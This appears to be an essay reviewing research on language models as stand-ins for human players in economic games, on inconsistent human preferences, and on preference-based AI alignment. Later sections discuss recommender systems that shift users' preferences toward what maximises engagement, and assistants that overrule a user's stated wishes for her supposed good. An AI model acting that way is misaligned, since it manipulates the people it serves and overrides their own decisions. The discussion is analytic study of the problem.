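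A good stand-in has to reproduce the distribution of human choices, not just their average. Suppose half of an assistant's users check all its work and the other half check none of it. A simulated user who checks each piece of work with a probability of one half matches the average. But an assistant trained with it would learn that every user catches half its mistakes, when half the users actually catch none. A stand-in also has to respond to changes in payoffs as people do.

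### Early comparisons

In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several language models, including GPT-4o, to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices did, so the models treated people as more rational than they are. People make a similar assumption about one another, and when the models inferred someone's preferences from her choices, their conclusions closely matched people's. A model that interprets behaviour much as people do can therefore still predict it poorly.

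In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) found a different weakness. Models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest but badly in those that require coordination, such as the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. Players who meet repeatedly can solve this by taking turns.

### Six models in two games

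*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in two experiments that other researchers had run with people. Three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The others, o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The first experiment was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock beats scissors by 4 points to 0 and the other wins are 3 to 1. The larger win makes rock tempting, so at equilibrium players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models instead chose each option about a third of the time.

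Many players also let the last result influence their next choice. This effect was statistically significant for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. People's habits varied, but after a loss, many of the models usually switched to the option that their last choice would have beaten, for example from rock to scissors.

Players then faced two simple programs for 50 rounds each. After a win, the first program usually repeated its choice, while the second usually switched to the option that its last choice had beaten. People finished 2.0 wins ahead of the first program on average and 6.4 ahead of the second. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first but 6.4 behind the second.

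The models' habit could explain both results. If a model loses with rock against paper and then switches to scissors, it beats the first program, which stays with paper, but loses to the second, which moves to rock. The models' success against the first program is therefore weak evidence that they had worked out its rule. DeepSeek-R1 did worst against the second program, finishing 20 wins behind.

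The second experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some games had a fixed length, and others continued after each round with a stated probability. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| | People | Six models together | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
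|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3 | 16.2 | 37.5 | 21.9 | 0 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2 | 33.3 | 100 | 31.2 | 0 |
| 50% chance | 27.4 | 38.4 | 100 | 48.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% chance | 37.6 | 37.8 | 98.7 | 36.6 | 0.8 |

The first two rows describe the same game in different words. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. In the last row, the models' average is almost identical to people's, but it combines a model that nearly always cooperated with one that almost never did. GPT-4o comes close to the human figure in that row, but it cooperated more when the chance of another round was 50 percent than when it was 75 percent, while people did the opposite.

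Zheng and colleagues tested only two games, and they warn that small changes in wording can alter a model's choices. Still, the comparison shows that an average can easily hide important differences.

### Too cooperative or too rational

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 112 people in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's choice. As first player, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time and people 30 percent. Across six sets of payoffs, people's rate varied from 18 to 43 percent, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94 and 100. People expected others to behave roughly as they did, whereas GPT-4o predicted that 53 percent of other players would cooperate as first player, far below its own rate.

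To summarise these choices, Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function like the earlier one for the ultimatum game, with an extra penalty of β for each point by which the player is ahead. They estimated β at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Suppose the first player has cooperated. The second can cooperate too, so that both get 65, or defect, getting 90 and leaving the first player 10. Leaving aside another small term, defecting is worth 90 − 80β to the second player, which is about 41 with GPT-4o's β and 71 with people's. Cooperating is worth 65, so the fitted function favours cooperation for GPT-4o and defection for people. With these payoffs, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 percent of the time and people did so 31 percent of the time.

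The researchers don't claim that GPT-4o really has such preferences. Its indifference to the payoffs suggests that it follows a fixed rule, such as "cooperate when possible". Its choices were also less random than people's, with an estimated noise parameter of 1.8, compared with 7.2 for people.

With the same prompts, the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini made the opposite error. Their cooperation rates fell to nearly zero, except when they had to accept or refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. Their rates were about as far from the human rate as GPT-4o's when people cooperated half the time, and closer than GPT-4o's when people rarely cooperated.

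Training for reasoning may cause this shift, although these models differ from GPT-4o in other ways. R1 and V3 are a better comparison because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, V3 cooperated 3 to 25 percent of the time, depending on the game's length, while R1 never cooperated more than 2 percent of the time. But Claude 3.7 cooperated 25 to 66 percent of the time, even though it used extended reasoning.

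### Twenty-five models

A much larger comparison suggests that the developer matters more than whether a model reasons at length. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, covering about 827,000 decisions. In coordination games, the models' scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6 percent of the mean. Scores for strategic depth and competitive play were also fairly similar. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

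Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 percent of the time both with and without extended reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's two rates differed by only 2 percentage points. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't necessarily reduce cooperation, and what a model learned in training may matter more.

Cooperation rates also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. A developer who had compared one model's behavior with people's before using it as a simulated user would have to repeat the comparison for its successor.

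People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of the models' range. But this figure comes from earlier research, and most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds. The last round allows a somewhat better comparison. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round of such games, when nobody can punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth.

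The models also didn't all face the same opponents. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each pairing, while the other sixteen also played each other. This affects the results because many models copy their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its opponent defected.

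Some low cooperation rates may result from recording errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that 78 percent of Kimi K2's answers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma were empty because the model's hidden reasoning had used up its 1,024-token limit. The researchers' program had recorded every empty answer as a defection, which made the model look shrewd. Affonso's token limits were at least four times higher, so this error is less likely there but still possible.

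A developer who combines several models might reproduce the spread of human choices in one game, but each model would still respond to changes in its own way. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adjusting a single model's settings, such as temperature, which controls randomness, alters its play but doesn't recreate people's mixture of reasoning depths or the way they revise their beliefs about others. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more cooperative than people and more like one another than people are.

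### Judging unfamiliar games

A language model's training data may include thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma, so new games are a better test of whether the model can anticipate human reasoning. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made 121 games by changing the board and rules of noughts and crosses. For example, players might need four in a row to win on a larger board, or might lose by making three in a row. They asked 238 people to estimate how the games would end before playing them.

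People's estimates closely matched those of a simple program that simulates about six games, looks only one move ahead and chooses moves with some randomness. This program explained 81 percent of the variation in people's average estimates (R² = 0.81), about as much as possible given the noise in the data. A program that looked about five moves ahead explained 65 percent, and one that moved at random explained 47 percent. These beginners seem to have reasoned sensibly but without thinking far ahead.

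In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then gave the games to language models. They could also estimate the result of perfect play for 78 games.

| | Match with perfect play (R²) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.62 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models came closer to both perfect play and people's estimates. GPT-5 came even closer to perfect play, but its estimates were further from people's. A developer simulating a beginner would have done better with the older o3 or the simple program than with GPT-5.

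It is unclear whether GPT-5 could imitate a beginner if asked. The original instructions told people and models to assume that both players played "reasonably". When the researchers changed this to "optimally", o3's estimates became about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, which improved little. They conclude that o3 can adjust to the kind of player described, but that GPT-5 has difficulty predicting less rational play. This is suggestive, but they compared only these two wordings. A detailed description of a beginner, or examples of beginners' estimates, might have helped GPT-5 more.

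### A theory of the gap

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that more capable models won't close the gap because people and models reach their choices differently. In this account, a human choice is the sum of two parts:

human choice = strategic answer + δ.

The strategic answer is what a standard game-theoretic model prescribes, and δ is a structured departure from that answer caused by people's limited memory, attention and reasoning. In a famous game, a language model can put together the strategic answer from textbooks, so its δ should be close to zero. Reasoning models are also limited, but by their computing budgets and the length of text they can process.

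The theory fits o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 well. It also fits an experiment by Kitadai and colleagues, in which models with better reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game and away from human results. But it does not fit GPT-4o, which cooperated 97 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where the strategic answer is to defect. Teo reviews fifteen studies and finds that models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. These findings don't form one consistent pattern, because cooperating more in a one-round prisoner's dilemma means moving away from equilibrium.

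Teo presents no new data but proposes tests that could prove the theory wrong. For instance, rewording a game should barely affect people's δ, while a model that only imitates human examples should be sensitive to the wording. People's departures should also be larger with a named opponent than with an anonymous crowd. In games that aren't in the training data, models should make different errors from people.

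### Training models on human choices

If instructions aren't enough, a developer can train a model on people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was better than established cognitive models at predicting the choices of people outside its training data. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure, and on some kinds of task it hadn't been trained on.

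*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a model works as the mind does, and that the training data behind such results should be examined carefully. A developer of simulated users can accept the first objection, because an assistant needs a partner that behaves like a person, whatever the mechanism. The second matters more, since a model that depends on having seen similar experiments could fail with real users. Predicting someone's next choice from her earlier ones is also easier than simulating her for a whole conversation. In the Minecraft experiments, a model that predicted single actions well drifted from human behaviour over a full game.

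Other attempts have had mixed results. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on responses from past social-science experiments, and the fine-tuned models matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better than the base model did. But Gao and colleagues found that no method, including prompting and simple fine-tuning, generalised well in a game where each player asks for 11 to 20 units of money and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other player.

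### Training models on a stated utility function

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to follow a utility function that the designer can write down, rather than to copy people. They had first tried just telling it to be selfish or moral, but it kept cooperating at high rates and still responded little to the payoffs.

They then fine-tuned one version to maximise its own expected payoff and another to maximise

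(1 − κ) × (payoff given its beliefs about others) + κ × (payoff if others acted as it does), with κ = 0.5.

The second term represents the moral question "What if everyone did this?" Each version learned from 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, which assumed that other players cooperate as often as people do. In one example, the expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 for cooperating first and 43.7 for defecting, so even a selfish player should cooperate first.

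In the game both versions were trained on, the selfish version never cooperated as second player, while the moral version returned cooperation 89 percent of the time. But the selfish version always cooperated as first player, even when its stated beliefs made defecting more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many examples where cooperating first was best.

The selfish preference transferred poorly to other games. In the trust game, where a player who receives an investment earns more by keeping everything, the selfish version gave money back 55 percent of the time. In the ultimatum game, refusing an 85:15 split left the responder with 10 points instead of 15. Accepting therefore scores higher under both utility functions, yet the selfish version always refused and the moral one accepted only 2 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people.

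Lu and colleagues describe the selfish version's behaviour as mostly payoff-maximising, but these results suggest that it had learned a pattern for one game more than a general aim. The utility function fitted to its choices also supports this, with a κ of 0.17 and a β of 0.22, when both should have been zero.

Training did affect behaviour in different settings. In a simulated market with two sellers, prompts that hinted at collusion led every version to charge more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least. When the prompts stressed competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral one charged less. When asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, the selfish version was less willing to buy one if its family might be on board, while the moral version's answer did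 not depend on who was inside. These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't make either version a good model of a person. A stated utility function may be more useful for designing an agent that acts for someone than for simulating that person.

### What an assistant would learn

We can use Lu and colleagues' measurements to calculate what an agent would learn from a poor stand-in. Suppose an AI negotiator moves first in one of two games. In game 1, each player gets 55 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. In game 2, the corresponding payoffs are 75, 30, 80 and 20. The table shows the negotiator's average payoff.

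| Second player | Game 1: cooperate | Game 1: defect | Game 2: cooperate | Game 2: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 24 | 48 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 20 | 74 | 31 |
| Someone who never cooperates | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

With people, the negotiator should defect in game 1 and cooperate in game 2. If it trained with GPT-4o, it would learn to cooperate in both games and would score 5 points less in game 1 than it would by defecting. A partner that never cooperated would teach it to defect in both, which would lower its score in game 2 by 16 points; o3-mini came close to being such a partner, since it hardly ever cooperated. The negotiator wouldn't learn from either partner that people's willingness to cooperate depends on the payoffs.

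An overly rational simulated user could also teach an assistant to misread people. If the simulated user always chose its preferred canteen meal, whatever the default, the assistant would learn that anyone who keeps the default wants it. A simulated rater that is too consistent makes a slight preference look strong. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer, the two-option formula gives that answer a lead of 0.4, but if the simulated rater picks it 95 percent of the time, the lead becomes 2.9.

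These consequences are inferences, because the studies measured how models choose in short games, usually for imaginary points. None of them trained an assistant with a simulated user and then tested it with people. People may also treat an AI differently from another person. In an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, people guessed lower numbers in a version of Nagel's game when their opponents were language models. So even a simulated user that perfectly reproduced how people play with one another could mispredict how they would treat an assistant.

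## Whether a consistent preference lies beneath human choices

A simulated user that chose exactly as people do would solve the problem of predicting their choices. An assistant also has to decide which of those choices to act on, which is hard when they contradict one another.

### Two choices that no utility function fits

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that decision theorists still disagree about. Suppose a lottery draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Each row of the table shows what a gamble pays.

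| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| **B** | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| **C** | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people prefer A, a sure million, to B, which offers a 10 percent chance of 5 million, an 89 percent chance of 1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer D, a 10 percent chance of 5 million, to C, an 11 percent chance of 1 million.

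No expected-utility function over money fits both choices. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1 million) > 0.10·u(5 million) + 0.89·u(1 million), so 0.11·u(1 million) > 0.10·u(5 million).

Someone who prefers D to C must have 0.10·u(5 million) > 0.11·u(1 million), the opposite of what preferring A to B implies. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether she picks A or B, and the same whether she picks C or D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so an ideal agent who picks A must also pick C.

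Adding random errors to the model doesn't explain why a person would prefer A to B but D to C. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person who picks A 80 percent of the time must also pick C 80 percent of the time, because A's advantage over B is exactly C's advantage over D. If she instead picks A and D 80 percent of the time each, a Boltzmann learner fits her choices best by concluding that she is indifferent in both cases. This implies that 5 million is worth only 1.1 times as much to her as 1 million. An assistant using that estimate would choose a sure million for her over a 90 percent chance of 5 million.

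A human-like agent can make both choices if it distorts probabilities. Suppose a person treats a 10 percent chance as 19 percent, an 11 percent chance as 20 percent and a 99 percent chance as 91 percent, which is roughly what Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory predicts. Suppose also that she assigns a value of 1 to 1 million and 1.3 to 5 million. In B, she has a 99 percent chance of at least 1 million, which gets a total weight of 0.91. Of that, 0.19 goes to 5 million and the remaining 0.72 to 1 million.

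| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With distorted probabilities | 1 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| With true probabilities | 1 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The first row predicts her choices of A and D. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed that professionals who decide for others should fit a model of this kind, then keep the utilities and discard the distortions. The second row does this and favors B and D, so on this account she was mistaken to take the sure million.

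Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, reached the opposite conclusion about himself. He first chose A and D, but after setting out the gambles as tickets, he decided that D had been his mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that expected utility theory requires either A with C or B with D, but doesn't determine which pattern is more rational.

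Perhaps neither choice is a mistake. She may dread the regret of leaving with nothing after refusing a sure million. If this regret would lower the value of that outcome by more than 2 on the scale above, then B is worth less than 1 even with the true probabilities, and an ideal agent would choose A and D. But a theory that can add any feeling to any outcome can fit almost any choices. This is the same ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found between a person's goals and her way of pursuing them.

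### Stripping away the errors

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which appear in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Behavioural welfare economics, which tries to measure people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent, has largely adopted this idea. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

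The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification. It works well when everyone agrees on what a mistake is. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers who sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to find the cheapest tariff, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less for the same energy.

Their other cases have no such standard. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, probably because the sellers thought about losing the mug and the choosers about gaining it. Being told that the mug is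 already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

In another experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack when choosing in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than when choosing just after lunch. This could mean that hunger distorts the afternoon choice, or equally that people who have just eaten underestimate how much they will enjoy a chocolate bar.

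Infante and colleagues argue that purification depends on an "inner rational agent", a part of the person that already has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell contains the mechanisms that psychologists study, such as attention, hunger and the fear of loss, and removing its influence is supposed to reveal what the inner agent wants. But nobody has described the psychological process by which this agent forms its preferences, and economists assume that it is rational. If people use attention and feeling to form their preferences, removing these may leave no preference. For example, a student with unlimited intelligence and perfect information about mugs would still have to decide how much she wants one.

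Hausman agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purification needs one. Suppose a woman cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and always regrets it. Her regret, her general concern for her health and the known effects of sugar are evidence that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. None of this requires a second agent inside her. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

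One way to make Hausman's reply more precise is to define purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent. This definition doesn't refer to any hidden process, so it avoids the charge of bad psychology. However, it may not pick out a single set of preferences. The person who chooses A and D can become consistent by changing just one choice, but it could be either one. The woman who binges is an easier case because her regret is evidence of which preference to keep. An assistant could look for similar evidence about other choices, but it may not find any.

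### Keeping only what the framing leaves unchanged

In 2008 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without reconstructing a hidden utility function. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but don't change the options. In the mug experiment, the ancillary condition is whether the student already holds the mug. One option counts as better than another only if people's choices favour it under every ancillary condition.

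Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. She would take the mug over $2 in both roles, so the mug is better for her than $2. She would take $10 over the mug in both roles, so $10 is better than the mug. At $5, her choice depends on her role, so the method doesn't rank the two options. An assistant that followed it wouldn't need to call either of her valuations a mistake, but it couldn't advise her at any price between $3.12 and $7.12.

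Someone still has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Time of day seems irrelevant to a snack that will arrive next week, but it would matter for a snack to eat now. The method also offers little help with the Allais paradox. The choice between A and B and the choice between C and D involve different options, so a person who always picks A and D doesn't contradict herself by this standard. The method records both preferences but can't be used to work out what she would want from a gamble she hasn't faced, whereas a utility function would give an answer for every gamble.

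### Options that a person cannot rank

Some gaps in a person's preferences remain even when the framing doesn't change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. If she found them equally good, a gift of $100 for emigrating would be enough to make her go, but it probably wouldn't be.

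A person may have no preference between emigrating and staying, and still have none when $100 is added to emigrating. A single utility function cannot represent this. It gives each option a number, so either one option is higher or the two are equal, and if they were equal, the $100 would make emigrating better. A set of utility functions can represent it if one option ranks above another only when every function in the set agrees. If one function gives most weight to freedom and another to security, they disagree about emigrating with or without the $100, but both rank emigrating with the $100 above emigrating without it.

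Economists have often treated incomplete preferences as irrational because they seem to expose people to exploitation. Suppose our emigrant holds a visa with the $100. She can't rank this against staying, so she agrees to give it up. Later she can't rank staying against a visa without the money, so she accepts that visa. She now has something she considers worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues follow the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen in answering that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the visa without the money. Her choices depend on her history, but nobody can exploit her in this way, so rationality does not require her to rank everything.

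Benavoli and colleagues showed that an assistant that assumes a user has a complete ranking of her options will treat any change of mind as an error. It may then steer her towards the option its estimate favours, even though she has not formed that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would instead explain what each choice involves and leave the decision to her.

### Preferences as evidence and not the target

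Incompleteness is one part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' wider case against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. They first reject the theory of rational choice as a description of people. People make systematic errors, and they form many of their preferences when they need them, out of reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each value that matters to her, then weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and finally decides. A utility function records the result but not the reasons, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation, where she might balance the same values differently.

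The usual reward functions are also limited because they add up a reward for each step, calculated from the current state and action. Paying a friend $20 may keep a promise or be a gift, and the reward can distinguish these only if the designer includes a record of the promise in the state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject expected utility as a standard that every rational agent must meet. Besides the argument about exploitation, they point out that many utility functions are too complex for any agent to maximise in a reasonable time. The standard also rules out very little, since even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. Above all, it governs how an agent pursues its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, so a consistent sadist can meet it.

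They propose that designers align each AI system with standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should respect a user's values as well as her immediate requests, admit when it doesn't know what she wants, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards. For example, if most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences would favour it, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto.

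In their view, RLHF already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would like to receive it. Their comparisons are therefore evidence about a shared standard, and the trained model is aligned with that standard more than with any individual's preferences.

Defenders of preference-based models can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that a single reward function is adequate for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Many of the other problems require richer models of preference, which already exist. A utility function over whole histories can assign value to keeping a promise, and a set of utility functions can represent the emigrant's preferences. A model can also include a preference for being treated honestly,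 whatever the outcome.

The proposed standards also depend on preferences, because an assistant that respects a user's values still has to find out what they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people haven't agreed on a rule, designers could use the rule they would have agreed on. Predicting that agreement requires a model of those people, which can be wrong in all the ways described so far. A standard negotiated by others may also suit an unusual user badly. Someone who wants blunt criticism would be better served by an assistant that followed her own preferences than by one that followed a general agreement to be gentle.

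This defence shows that alignment needs models of preference, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't deny, but it is less successful in showing that such models are enough. Even a fully detailed model of each person's preferences wouldn't determine how much weight a copyright holder's objection should have against a reader's enjoyment. The practical disagreement is about who should settle such questions and how, and the proposal from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is still only an outline on this point. It doesn't specify who counts as affected or what happens when powerful parties refuse to negotiate, though it argues that people can agree on basic rules more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's welfare.

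### When the machine changes what a person wants

In an assistance game, θ describes what the person wants and stays the same throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which θ can change, including as a result of the machine's own actions.

Bob uses a recommender system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see them. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he returns to his original views.

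Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can urge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. If it does, she becomes energetic, is glad of the encouragement, and thinks the trainer should urge her even when she is tired. If it stops, she becomes tired again.

Both stories have the same payoffs. In each round, the original self values being left alone at 10 and the machine's influence at −100. The changed self values being left alone at −100 and the influence at 100. Over ten rounds, the totals depend on whose judgement counts:

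| Whose judgement counts | Machine never acts | Machine acts every round |
|---|---|---|
| The original self | 100 | −1,000 |
| The changed self | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever self is present in each round | 100 | 800 |

Most people would say that the machine should leave Bob alone, and many would say that it should encourage Diana. But the two games are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only their payoffs must recommend the same thing in both. Fixing θ doesn't avoid the problem, because the designer then has to decide whether the influence is manipulation before solving for the best policy. If she sets θ to the original self's preferences, all influence counts as harm, and if she sets it to the changed self's, all influence counts as help.

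Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods make this decision without stating it. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are closest to the last row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. In the example, such a system would start influencing Bob if it planned at least three rounds ahead, because the later gains would then outweigh his initial objection. Planning only one round ahead would protect Bob but can encourage clickbait, which raises engagement now and erodes the user's trust later.

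Always using the original self's judgement can trap people, even though it seems safer. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to draw him back if he began to change his mind. It can also leave someone miserable. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

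Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals lets the machine act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it forbids the trainer from ever encouraging Diana, because her tired self objects.

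One reply is that the two games look identical only because the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer to push her, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that models should probably include preferences about being changed, which theirs can express only indirectly. Including them would distinguish Bob from Diana if the two had expressed such preferences beforehand. It wouldn't settle every case, because Bob may later be grateful for his new beliefs, and Diana, once tired, may regret hiring a trainer. Counting only the views people held before the change would also rule out some good teaching, since students don't always want to learn what they later value.

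This problem also limits Christiano's defence of assistance games, which assumes that a person's preferences are fixed before the machine acts. If they are not, a machine that aims to satisfy whatever preferences she ends up with may do better by steering her towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Three different aims

A designer may want a better human model to predict what people do, to serve what they would choose on reflection, or to respect what they say now. These aims coincide for an ideal agent who speaks honestly, because she does what she would choose on reflection and says so. A game with such a player can therefore use one θ for all three purposes, but with real people the three purposes often require different values of θ.

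Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food.

To predict what Alice will do, the assistant needs to model her as a human-like agent, including her hunger and changing moods. Suppose such a model correctly predicts that she will ask for fast food on seven Fridays out of ten. This is useful for training an assistant or planning around her behaviour, but it doesn't show that the assistant should place the order before she asks. Similarly, a model that reproduces the Allais choices doesn't show which gamble to buy for someone.

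The ideal agent is most useful when the assistant aims to serve what Alice would choose on reflection. It then acts as a standard for her choices rather than a description of them. Once she has decided how much her health and enjoyment matter, the assistant can use it to find the meals that fit those priorities. The assistant still needs the human-like agent to infer her priorities from her imperfect choices. Neither model guarantees that reflection would produce a single answer. It probably would for the energy tariffs, but it might not for the mug or the choice of country.

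To respect what Alice says now, an assistant has to understand her words and follow a rule about which instructions take priority. It needs neither model of choice, and either can get in the way. An assistant that is certain of her utility function may overrule her for her own good, and one with a detailed model of her biases may dismiss her request as a symptom of hunger. Giving a shutdown command absolute priority over the assistant's other goals prevents this for that one instruction, whatever the assistant believes about her.

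But Alice has given two instructions, and she meant the earlier one to bind her later self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea that each role has its own standard can help here. A delivery app could reasonably accept tonight's order. A health coach that Alice had asked to refuse such orders could first remind her of the arrangement, and they could have agreed at the start on how she may cancel it, for instance by giving a day's notice.
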